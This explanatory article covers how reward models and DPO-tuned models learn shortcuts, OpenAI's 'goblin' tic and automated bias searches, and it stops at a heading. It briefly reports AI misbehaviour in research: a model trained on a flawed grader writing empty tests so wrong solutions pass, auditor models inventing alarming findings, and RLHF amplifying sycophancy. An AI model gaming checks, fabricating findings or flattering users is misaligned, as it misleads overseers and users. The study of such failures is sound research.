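# Finding hidden shortcuts in reward models and feedback-tuned models without a list of attributes to check

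## How reward models learn shortcuts, and why a fixed list of attributes misses some

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to a response written by an AI system. Developers use these scores to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The reward model learns its scoring rule from preference data instead of using one written by people. Each example in the data contains a prompt, two or more responses, and a label recording which response a person or another AI system preferred.

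A reward model can learn to rely on features that accompany good answers in its training data but don't make an answer good, such as length, bold type or invented quotations. These features are called shortcuts. The problem is older than reward models. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) gives the example of an image classifier that should tell waterbirds from landbirds by the look of the bird but uses the background instead, since most photographs of waterbirds contain water. When a reward model relies on a shortcut, the error spreads to a second model that trains on its scores.

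Researchers found the best-known shortcuts by first suspecting them and then testing for them. Several groups have since built attribute-free searches, in which no person lists possible shortcuts beforehand.

### Preference data and the Bradley–Terry model

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used preference labels from three sources: human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions, upvotes on a technical forum, and synthetic pairs in which a language model received different instructions for the better and the worse response. Human labels are often hasty judgments. A labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

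Most reward models turn such labels into scores through the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the probability that response A beats response B depend only on the gap between their rewards:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here σ is the logistic function, so a score gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means that A wins about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed labels as probable as possible, by minimizing −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Adding the same number to the scores of all responses to one prompt leaves these differences unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary for each prompt.

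The model assumes that every response has a single hidden quality score, but real preferences break this assumption. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A because a different attribute decides each comparison. It also describes annotators who want different things. A reward model has to compress these conflicting preferences into a single score for each response.

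### Two ways of tuning on feedback

The older route is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a reward model on the preference data, then adjust the language model towards responses that score well. A penalty keeps the language model near its starting point: training maximizes the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the response probabilities have moved. If training reached the exact optimum, every response would end up with

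new probability = old probability × e^(reward/β) / Z

where Z is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no separate reward model. Solving the equation above for the reward gives β·log(new probability / old probability), plus a term in Z. The Z term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the gap between their rewards. Developers can put that gap into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the language model directly on the preference pairs. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, call the β·log term the implicit reward. A DPO model is therefore also a reward model, and it can learn shortcuts from the same data. A feedback-tuned model is a language model trained either with a separate reward model or with DPO.

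### How a feature acquires reward of its own

Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs of answers to factual questions, with one correct and one wrong answer in each pair. The labelers always choose the correct answer and don't care about layout. In 80 pairs, the correct answer happens to be a numbered list and the wrong one plain prose. In the other 20, the formats are reversed.

Suppose the reward model can detect whether an answer is a list, and also has a rough signal of correctness that identifies the right answer in 90% of pairs, whatever the layout. The Bradley–Terry loss is then lowest when the correctness signal adds ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20 points of reward and the list format adds ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. The model therefore rewards lists even though format played no part in any label. If the correctness signal improves to 99%, it adds about 4.60 points, but the list format still adds 1.39. The format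 stops helping to predict the labels only when the model can detect correctness without error. More pairs from the same source would not change these numbers.

A preference label records which response won but not why. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a reward model can therefore learn to favor a trait that many winners share, such as detail or a polite tone, on all prompts, including those where it is irrelevant. Such a shortcut reflects a real pattern in the training data. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a widely used preference dataset. When only one of the two responses had a list-like structure, annotators had chosen that one 65.5% of the time. A reward model that used only this feature would score the structured response about 0.64 points higher.

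Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, worked out a general form of the effect for DPO, in a simplified model whose reward is a weighted sum of features and whose reward gaps are small. With one feature that makes answers good (the core feature) and one that does not (the spurious feature), their solution for the weight on the spurious feature reduces to

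w = (2/β) × (V·m − K·q) / (V·U − K²)

Here m is the average difference between preferred and rejected responses in the spurious feature, and q is the average difference in the core feature. V and U are the average squared differences in the core and spurious features, respectively, and K is the average product of the two differences. The weight can become nonzero because the spurious feature appears more often in preferred responses (m is not 0) or because it moves together with the core feature (K is not 0). The two terms can cancel, but only by coincidence, so the theorem holds "generically" rather than always. The formula does not include the number of pairs.

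Their experiments confirm this beyond the simplified model. A neural network scored about 25% on a test that reversed the training correlations, and did no better as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs, according to the group's plain-language account, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF trained AIs generalize better*. They also tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to recommend hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined the better hotel, while street number, lobby size and similar details correlated with it almost perfectly. The tuned model chose correctly 92% of the time while the correlation held, 74% when the researchers removed it and 64% when they reversed it. A correlation of 0.99 is far stronger than anything in ordinary preference data, so these figures demonstrate the mechanism but give little indication of how large its effect usually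 is.

Optimization then amplifies the shortcuts the reward model has learned. Under the RLHF formula, a reward bonus of 1.39 for lists multiplies the odds of a list over an equally good plain answer by 4 when β is 1, and by 4^10, more than a million, when β is 0.1. The formula describes the optimum, and actual training stops well short of it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that light optimization makes a model agree with mistaken users more often if, among the responses the untuned model would give, agreement earns more reward on average than correction. If the untuned model almost never agrees with falsehoods, there is little agreement to amplify.

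### Attributes and counterfactual pairs

To check a reward model for a shortcut, a researcher needs an attribute, such as "contains a numbered list." An attribute is a feature of a response, stated in words, with a test for whether a given response has it.

Comparing the average scores of responses with and without lists can't show whether a reward model favors lists themselves, because responses with lists may also be longer or more often correct. The usual remedy is a counterfactual pair, two versions of one response that differ, as far as possible, only in the attribute being tested. Bharadwaj and colleagues give the example of a sentence naming three benefits of exercise and a version that numbers them. If the reward model consistently scores the numbered version higher, the list format is the cause.

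A language model usually does the rewriting, and it may also polish the text. To cancel this out, Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrite the text to add the attribute, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, so both versions carry the rewriter's habits.

### The shortcuts people found by hand

Length was the first shortcut identified. In October 2023, Singhal and colleagues showed that on their question-answering data, all but 2% of the reward gained in RLHF came from longer answers. They then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. The resulting model's answers beat the untuned model's in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% for the model trained on the learned reward. An LLM judge, a language model prompted to pick the better of two responses, made these comparisons,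 and such judges may also favor longer answers.

Sycophancy, or telling users what they already believe, was documented in the same month. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found it in several commercial assistants, and also found that responses matching a user's views were more likely to be preferred in existing preference data, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026).

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested seven formatting patterns, including bold type, lists, links and emojis. They also measured how little data it takes to create a formatting bias. A reward model trained on data without any lists scored the list version of a response higher 51% of the time, which is about chance. When they added pairs favoring lists, amounting to 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 77.5%. The same share of pairs favoring bold type raised the figure for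 bold versions from 57.5% to 88%.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of stated confidence by appending a random confidence score to responses. Given identical text, reward models favored the copy with a score of 7 to 10 over the copy with 0 to 3, even when the answer was poor. The experiment tested stated numbers and bears only indirectly on assured tone, although Zhang and colleagues found that both people and GPT-4 lean towards affirmative phrasing.

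By June 2025, Bharadwaj and colleagues had tested reward models for five suspected shortcuts side by side: length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. On jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs.

### What a fixed list leaves out

Each of these studies began with a suspected shortcut. Testing for it can confirm it or rule it out, but gives no information about other shortcuts.

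Repairs that target a fixed list of biases can also miss others. Junsoo Park and colleagues retrained a reward model on data designed to remove several known biases, but not formatting bias. When Zhang and colleagues tested the retrained model, it still chose the bold version in 77.5% of pairs, and its preference for lists had grown from 68.5% to 84%. A newer method, *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), edits the final layer of a reward model and raises its accuracy on three tests of bias by 7 to 18 percentage points on average. It chooses which corrections to apply to each new dataset, but only for attributes defined in advance.

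A longer list would help only up to a point, because too many features might correlate with quality to list them all, and no one would think of some of them. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, found that a leading reward model often scored responses higher when they had three spaces between words. A check can also miss an attribute that is on the list if it averages over too many kinds of prompt. The same reward model favored lists in how-to guides but showed no such preference on a broad mixture of prompts.

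Developers can weaken shortcuts without knowing what they are. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues add "ties" to the training data, which are pairs of equally good responses with the winner picked at random. This shrinks the weight on any spurious feature that differs within the pairs. In the hotel test, adding ties whose responses differed strongly in the irrelevant details raised accuracy from 64% to 87% when the correlations were reversed. Someone must still recognize when two responses are equally good, and the method doesn't show the developer what the model had been relying on.

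### The steps of an automated search

Most attribute-free searches propose candidate features, put them into words, test whether the model responds to them, and decide whether that response is undesirable.

Proposals often come from a language model that reads responses together with their scores and describes the patterns it finds in words. The other common source is a sparse autoencoder. A language model or reward model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and a single number seldom corresponds to anything a person would recognize. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites such a list as a few active features out of many. A common version multiplies the list by a learned matrix, keeps only the largest values, and sets the rest to zero. It is trained to reconstruct the original list from the values that remain. Because only a few features can be active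 at once, each tends to specialize, for instance in apologies or computer code.

The features come without names. Liu and colleagues solve this by assigning some of them to length, confidence and other attributes before training, which again requires a list. In an attribute-free search, a person or a language model names the features after training by reading the texts in which each is most active and writing a description. The description may be narrower than the feature, or wrong.

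The test again uses counterfactual pairs, but testing 200 useless candidates at the usual 5% significance level would produce about ten false positives on average. Wang and colleagues therefore use new prompts to retest the candidates that pass, and tighten the significance threshold in proportion to the number being retested.

The last step requires a standard for what is undesirable. Wang and colleagues count an attribute as a bias if the reward model gives higher scores to responses that have it, while an LLM judge prefers the version without it. This works only to the extent that the judge doesn't share the bias, and judges have shortcuts too. The judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose the sycophantic version of a response roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

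The choice of judge depends on what "spurious" means. Provisionally, a feature is spurious if changing it, while keeping everything that makes the response good, should not change the preference. This definition depends largely on the word "should", whose meaning is disputed. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a spurious attribute as one that fails to predict the right answer, whereas Steinmann and colleagues hold that the intended task determines whether a feature is spurious, however well it predicts.

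## OpenAI's goblins: a reward shortcut found by hand

Starting in late 2025, OpenAI's models used the words "goblin" and "gremlin" increasingly often in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026) traces the habit to a reward the company had designed to encourage a playful style. It describes the full investigation, from the first complaints to the repair. People made each decisive step by following up on something odd.

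### From complaints to one personality

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check it for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked colleagues to include them in the check. OpenAI found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company did not consider these levels alarming at the time.

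A few months later, with GPT-5.4, the words became much harder to overlook. In a web forum post titled *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, the user pants2 reported three mentions of goblins in four messages, including the phrase "legal goblins". Another user guessed that the cause was a hidden watermark. A third pointed out that engineers already use "gremlins in the machine" to describe hidden complexity, and thought the model might have learned that such metaphors explain a lot in one word.

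OpenAI's second analysis broke the mentions down by personality. ChatGPT lets users choose a personality for it, and each choice places a different system prompt, a set of standing instructions, ahead of the conversation. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", OpenAI reported. Per response, that is about 78 times as many mentions as in the rest of ChatGPT. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives the changes between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 for each personality:

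| Personality | Change in "goblin" mentions |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient, Professional | fell |

The Nerdy prompt included an instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language", which explains some of the whimsy but not why mentions of goblins kept growing from one release to the next. OpenAI therefore suspected that the growth came from the training that teaches models to follow personality instructions.

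### The comparison that found the cause

During reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs for the same task, and one or more reward signals score them. OpenAI used Codex, its AI coding agent, to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not.

Suppose a task asks for an explanation of recursion, and two of eight outputs mention a goblin. The "uplift" for that task is the average score of those two minus the average score of the other six. Averaging the uplift over all tasks in a dataset gives one number for each reward signal, which is positive if the signal favors the creature words. Comparing outputs within a task matters because some tasks, such as writing a fantasy story, might lead to both more goblins and higher scores for unrelated reasons.

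The reward signal for the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. OpenAI did not publish the list of datasets, their number or the size of the uplift. A share of 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets (16 of 21). If the words had no effect on the reward, 16 or more of 21 datasets would show an uplift only about 1% of the time. OpenAI also does not say whether the signal came from a reward model trained on preference data or from an LLM judge with written instructions.

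The outputs in this comparison were not counterfactual pairs. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout than one that doesn't, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. The reward may therefore have favored the creature words themselves, as OpenAI believes, or playful answers that happened to contain them. Replacing "goblin" with a neutral word and scoring the answer again would distinguish between these explanations, but OpenAI reports no such test.

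The difference is smaller than it looks for the trained model, because reinforcement learning makes a high-scoring answer more likely as a whole, including words that contributed nothing to the score. The model can therefore learn to use a word often just because it appeared in high-scoring answers.

Neither explanation shows where the first goblins came from, since a reward can only amplify what a model already writes. OpenAI rejected a general internet trend as the cause, because a trend would have spread more evenly across personalities. The blogger Bogdanovici, in *how an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, finds that argument reasonable but insufficient, and suggests that the word came from internet culture and the reward then selected it. The two accounts are compatible, and the uneven spread is evidence only about the reward's selection of the word.

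### How the habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions of goblins also increased in conversations without it. To find out whether the habit was transferring, the company tracked mentions during training, with and without the prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate with the prompt doubled from 2% to 4%, a rate of 0.02% without it would have grown to about 0.04%.

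Transfer of this kind is possible because the same network produces the answers under every prompt. An adjustment that makes "goblin" likelier in one setting can make it likelier in others. OpenAI describes a second route, through the reuse of the model's own outputs:

1. The Nerdy reward gives high scores to playful answers, some of which contain "goblin".
2. Reinforcement learning makes such answers more common, so the word turns up in more of the outputs generated during training.
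3. Developers reuse some of these outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given texts.
4. The fine-tuned model uses the word more readily, and its outputs can supply the next set of examples.

From the third step on, the habit can continue without the reward that created it. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing the two words, which supports this part of the explanation. It did not report training a model without those examples, so the relative importance of the two routes is unknown.

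In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the spread under controlled conditions. They fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on answers that always included the word "Goblin", keeping the system prompt the same. They then asked new questions under other prompts. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen used the word in 56% of its answers under that prompt and in 39% under the others. For Llama, the figures were 60% and 51%.

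Other training prompts kept the habit from spreading as far. The researchers measured how far each prompt moved a model's internal state from its state with no special instructions. Across four habits and 15 training prompts, habits tended to spread less when the prompt moved the state farther, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Their "Playful Mentor" prompt, whose name echoes the wording of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, confined the habit well, with a goblin rate 62 percentage points higher under that prompt than under the others.

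On this evidence, a habit rewarded only under the Nerdy prompt should have stayed mostly there. It partly did, since two-thirds of the goblins still appeared under that prompt. Training history may explain some of the rest. When Zhao and colleagues first taught the goblin habit without a system prompt and then taught it again under a distinctive one, the average gap between that prompt and the others shrank from 63.5 points to 4.8. Large developers also train in several stages, and if a model has already learned a habit without a special prompt, the effects of training it further under one prompt may spread widely to others.

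These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, whereas the goblin habit in OpenAI's models began in reinforcement learning. A separate experiment by Zhao and colleagues came closer to OpenAI's case by training Qwen on programming problems with a flawed grader, which accepted any solution whose own test function ran without an error. The model learned to write empty tests for wrong solutions. It did so in 50% of its answers under the training prompt and in 54% under a prompt that forbade it. Anthropic researchers had reported the same kind of persistence in 2025.

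Zhao and colleagues also tested a remedy, which penalized any change in the model's answers under the default prompt while training continued under the special one. In the goblin experiment, the model then used the word in 4% to 6% of answers under other prompts, but still in more than 60% under the training prompt. In the programming experiment, cheating fell to 0.2% or less everywhere, and the model kept most of its gain in accuracy. A developer could apply the penalty without knowing what the unwanted habit is, but the penalty would not help the developer find it.

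### The repair, and why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. For future training, it removed the reward signal and filtered out examples containing creature words. OpenAI had searched further and found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, but that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

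These measures came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. The model had already learned the habit, so removing the prompt that first encouraged it could not undo it.

Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tried GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction, which bans goblins, pigeons and all other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. PC Gamer called this a band-aid that leaves the root cause in place. That is fair for GPT-5.5, because the instruction does not change the model's weights. The changes to the reward and the data address the cause only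 in later models.

### What the discovery depended on

OpenAI first counted the words because one researcher remembered seeing them. If that researcher had seen different answers, the November check would have covered other tics instead of these two. None of the usual warning signs led OpenAI to the problem, which it contrasts with faults that make an evaluation score collapse or a training metric jump and that point back to a specific change.

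The count showed that the words were spreading but not why. OpenAI didn't find the cause until GPT-5.4, when the habit was strong enough for users to complain about it and concentrated enough for a breakdown by personality to expose it. Codex then made it quick to compare rewards, but it needed people to supply the two words used to sort the outputs.

Researchers could in principle run the same comparison on every word in the vocabulary, without first suspecting a particular one. For a reward that favors playfulness, this search would return a long list of words common in playful writing, and someone would still have to decide which were a problem. It would also miss habits that do not depend on a single word, such as a standard way of opening an answer or arranging an argument. "Goblin" was easier to detect because it is rare in ordinary prose and simple to count.

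OpenAI's text reports relative increases without absolute rates, so it is unclear how easy the shortcut was to find. A rise of 175% could be from 4 to 11 mentions per 1,000 responses or from 4 to 11 per million. An automated search that reads a few thousand responses would probably encounter the word "goblin" at the first rate but miss it at the second.

### Auditing tools and a case from Anthropic

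OpenAI writes that the investigation led to new tools for auditing model behavior, but does not describe them. The company had published a related method a month earlier, without reference to goblins. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ARGO, a method for describing in words what a reward model rewards. One language model writes a rubric, a list of grading criteria, without a person supplying any of them. An LLM judge then applies the rubric to pairs of responses, and the rubric's score depends on how closely the judge's preferences match the reward model's. Reinforcement learning trains the first model to write rubrics that match more closely.

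ARGO produced a rubric for a reward model trained on the preferences of ordinary chat users. The rubric rated concrete deliverables highly "even if minor inaccuracies" were present, and it listed preferences for accepting the user's premise and for a confident tone. ARGO also found that a reward model for web page design emphasized appearance over function. In one of the researchers' examples, the model preferred a better-looking page with broken buttons.

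ARGO would probably have missed the goblins. It looks for criteria that improve agreement over a whole dataset, and a criterion about a word that appears in 1% of the pairs can raise agreement by at most one percentage point. The best rubrics for ordinary chat users matched about 76% of the reward model's choices, so the model could have many small preferences that no rubric mentions. Sodhi and colleagues note that a single rubric can be too coarse when preferences vary between kinds of task. The Nerdy reward, which applied to only one personality, is an extreme case of this.

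Developers also cannot yet predict where a rewarded habit will turn up. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that the field has no "satisfactory theory of generalization" and is unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. Developers therefore have to look at what their models do after training.

Anthropic has reported more damaging reward failures. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained language models to question other models and uncover hidden behavior. Their first reward scored how concerning the findings were, and their second checked whether the auditor had identified a behavior planted in the target. Under these rewards, the auditors learned to make up alarming findings or state conclusions they had not established. The researchers switched to a judge that compared two investigations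 of the same target, which was more robust, and added targets with nothing to find to keep false alarms rare.

To see what the auditors had learned, Rosu and Wang used a small language model to summarize the strategy in each of 81,000 transcripts and an algorithm to group similar summaries. They did not start with a list of suspected tricks. The groups were named only afterwards, and the researchers condensed them into 14 types of strategy.

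## Evolutionary search for reward model biases in plain language

OpenAI's comparison of reward signals worked only after people had supplied the words "goblin" and "gremlin." Wang and colleagues, who found the preference for triple spaces mentioned earlier, built a search that doesn't need people to suggest what to look for. A language model guesses what a reward model might be rewarding, software tests each guess, and a language model then writes variations on the best ones for the next round. The search produces a list of short descriptions in English. It uses only the reward model's inputs and outputs, so an outside auditor could run it without access to the model's internals. The work appeared at ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference.

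### What counts as a bias

An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, stands in for people, because asking them about hundreds of attributes would be expensive. Each attribute A gets two numbers, both measured on counterfactual pairs:

R(A) = average of (reward with A − reward without A)

J(A) = share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with A, with a tie counting as half

A is a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5.

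The second condition excludes habits that the judge doesn't count against an answer. In answers to Python questions, closing with "Hope this helps!" raised the reward by about 0.9, but the judge favored neither version, with a win rate of 0.50. The phrase therefore doesn't qualify as a bias, although it adds nothing to an answer and shouldn't affect its score. The search could miss a verbal tic like "goblin" for the same reason.

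### The search loop

The search runs on one topic at a time because some preferences, such as favoring lists in how-to guides, disappear on a broad mixture of prompts. Wang and colleagues wrote 20 topic descriptions, such as "User asks for medical advice for common health issues," and language models expanded each into scenarios and then into prompts. Six open models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, generated the answers.

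1. **Propose.** A language model reads several answers to the same prompt, together with their scores, and lists features that separate the high scores from the low ones. The researchers reverse the scores first, so the answer that the reward model liked best appears to be the worst. This leads the language model to look for faults in it. They also don't mention reward model biases, in case the language model simply repeats the well-known ones.
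2. **Cluster.** A language model groups candidates that mean the same thing and keeps one from each group. The first round starts with 64.
3. **Rewrite and measure.** GPT-5-mini adds each attribute to sampled answers, changing as little else as possible. The reward model and the judge then compare the versions, which gives R(A) and J(A).
4. **Select.** The software drops up to 40% of the candidates for low reward and up to 30% for a high judge win rate. From the rest, it keeps the 16 closest to the Pareto frontier.
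5. **Mutate.** A language model sees each survivor's history and writes four variations on it. The survivors and their variations return to the second step.

The Pareto frontier is a way of ranking candidates on two goals without weighing one against the other. A candidate is on the frontier if no other candidate is at least as good on both goals and better on at least one. Suppose the goals are a high reward gain and a low judge win rate, and attribute X scores 1.0 and 0.40, Y scores 0.6 and 0.10, and Z scores 0.5 and 0.30. Z is off the frontier because Y is better on both goals. X and Y are both on it because X has the higher reward gain and Y has the lower win rate. If the frontier has too few candidates to fill the 16 places, the software keeps those candidates, finds the frontier of the rest, and repeats.

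After four rounds of mutation, the search has tested up to 320 candidates on a topic, and the ten best go on to validation. Validation uses new prompts and three rewriters (GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast), so that an effect is less likely to be an artifact of one rewriter. Each candidate must meet both halves of the definition with statistical significance after the Bonferroni correction for multiple tests described earlier. With ten candidates, the correction lowers a 5% threshold to 0.5%.

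Typically, zero to five candidates per topic pass. The researchers then read them, remove near-duplicates, and keep only those that people would find undesirable.

### Ten biases in a leading reward model

The search targeted Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which at the time ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. The search produced 17 candidate biases from 7 of the 20 topics. Wang and colleagues committed to testing all 17 on a further set of unseen prompts, and ten were significant at the 1% level for both the reward model and the judge. The ranges below cover the three rewriters.

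| Topic | Attribute added | Change in reward | Judge win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up events | Quotation from a named official, without a source | +1.10 to +1.29 | 0.08 to 0.18 |
| AI consciousness | Explanations of terms in parentheses | +1.47 to +2.16 | 0.26 to 0.39 |
| AI consciousness | Claim to learn continuously | +0.57 to +0.95 | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| Political opinions | Opening claim to be objective and unbiased | +1.16 to +1.33 | 0.36 to 0.41 |
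| Political opinions | Triple spaces between words | +1.00 to +1.27 | 0.02 |
| Conspiracy theories | Praise for vigilance as responsible skepticism | +0.24 to +1.05 | 0.09 to 0.36 |
| Conspiracy theories | Suggestion to see a mental health professional if distressed | +2.46 to +3.20 | 0.17 to 0.26 |
| Conspiracy theories | Encouragement to gather evidence | −0.17 to +2.08 | 0.11 to 0.55 |
| Unethical requests | Checklist for reporting the behavior | +0.58 to +2.07 | 0.12 to 0.33 |
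| Unethical requests | Common mistakes that get people caught | +0.12 to +1.87 | 0.21 to 0.57 |

Two of the ten biases have weaker support than the other eight, which hold with at least two rewriters. The final test requires an effect to appear with at least two of the three rewriters, but it checks the reward model and the judge separately, so a bias can pass even if only one rewriter meets both halves of the definition. The reward fell slightly when Grok added the encouragement to gather evidence, and the judge slightly preferred the result when Claude Haiku added it. Only the rewrites by GPT-5-mini, which also guided the search, met both halves. The same is true of the mistakes that get people caught, if Grok's reward gain of 0.12, which is well within the margin of error, counts as no effect.

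All ten come from sensitive topics, and none from everyday ones such as coding, mathematics or workplace email. Short refusals may be part of the reason. In one published example, a user asks the assistant to confirm that contrails are a cover story, and the original answer is "I can't help with that." Adding the suggestion to see a professional lengthens the answer from 5 words to 18. The reward model may have favored the suggestion itself or just a less abrupt reply.

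The researchers told the rewriters to keep the length about the same. GPT-5-mini graded the pairs for unnecessary changes, and at least 95% of each rewriter's pairs scored 9 or 10 out of 10. However, adding a sentence to a five-word answer still makes it much longer, and later work tries to correct for such side effects.

### From a typo to triple spaces

The triple-space bias began with a typo in one sampled answer about politics. Wang and colleagues traced the line of attributes that followed:

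| Generation | Attribute | Change in reward | Judge win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 2 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 3 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 0.22 |
| 4 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 0.03 |

The reward model gave lower scores to responses with either of the first two attributes, so neither was a bias. They probably survived because the judge almost never chose the versions with errors, which kept them near the Pareto frontier. A search that selected for reward alone would have been more likely to drop them before reaching extra spacing.

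By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gain of 0.91 gives the version with extra spacing a 71% chance of being preferred, but the judge chose it in only 22% of pairs. For triple spaces, the gain of 0.41 corresponds to a 60% chance, and the judge chose that version in only 3% of pairs. Neither attribute beats the other on both goals. These figures come from small batches of prompts used during the search. On the unseen prompts, the gain for triple spaces was larger, between 1.00 and 1.27, or 73% to 78%.

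Wang and colleagues then tested triple spaces on all 20 topics. The average change in reward was positive for 13 topics and negative for 7. It ranged from +2.37 for conspiracy theories to −3.68 for workplace emails, where the spaced version would have only about a 2% chance of being preferred to the original. The mean over the 20 topics is 0.07, so a search on an even mixture of them would probably have missed the bias.

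No one has yet explained this preference. The researchers found triple spacing in none of the sampled answers they checked. If it is just as rare in the preference data, the reward model can't have learned to associate it with good answers, and the preference may be an accident of how the model processes unusual text. Researchers could investigate this by comparing reward models that had the same training but started from different language models, as *One Bias After Another* (2026) does with three Skywork models for the biases it studies.

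### Invented details

The bias towards unsourced quotations appeared in prompts about events that never happened, such as a rumored software update. In one pair, the original answer says it can't provide information about specific newspaper articles. The rewrite adds a denial from an editor-in-chief called Jane Doe, whom the rewriter made up.

This led the researchers to write and test a broader attribute of their own: specific invented details and subtly false information about the event. The rewriters had to preserve the length, the style and whether the answer refused or complied. The reward rose by 2.52 on average, which corresponds to a 93% chance of being preferred, but the judge chose the version with invented details in only 15.6% of pairs. An earlier study had found that RLHF can make models more convincing to people without making them more accurate. Wang and colleagues speculate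 that reward models with this bias may be one reason.

The search proposed only the narrow version, a quotation from an official. A person recognized that it might be part of a wider problem, which turned out to have about twice the effect on the reward.

### Do repeated rounds help?

Best-of-N search, which generates all the candidates at once and keeps the best, would be simpler than evolving them. Wang and colleagues compared three versions of their search, each with 320 candidates per topic. One used five rounds of testing with four variations per survivor, another used three rounds with eight variations, and the third tested everything in a single round. The single-round version also included variations on its first ideas, but a language model wrote them before any results were available.

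The five-round search did best and the single-round search worst, both on a plot of reward gain against judge win rate and on a score that discounts attributes with similar meanings. The researchers ran each version only once, and 6 of the 20 topics produced attributes that passed validation. They say firm conclusions would need more runs.

Two searches that produce the same number of candidates can also use different amounts of computation. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reexamined 600 runs in which language models repeatedly improved computer programs. Producing an evolved program took about six times as many tokens, the small units of text that language models process, as writing one from scratch, so comparisons at equal numbers of programs had let evolution use far more tokens. At equal token counts, evolution beat independent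 sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of task and method. In the other three, all on one geometry problem, it still led by 23% to 28%.

This problem is probably smaller in the search for biases, where most of the cost comes from calling the judge rather than writing candidates. Based on the published settings, the five-round search tested candidates on about 10% more prompts in total than the single-round search, though it may also have sent more candidates to the judge.

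Oved and colleagues attribute the difference between their tasks to the fact that, in the geometry problem, repeatedly editing a good program keeps improving it. The progression from a typo to triple spaces suggests that some reward model biases can also be found through successive improvements, but one example can't show how common such biases are.

### Planted biases and rare attributes

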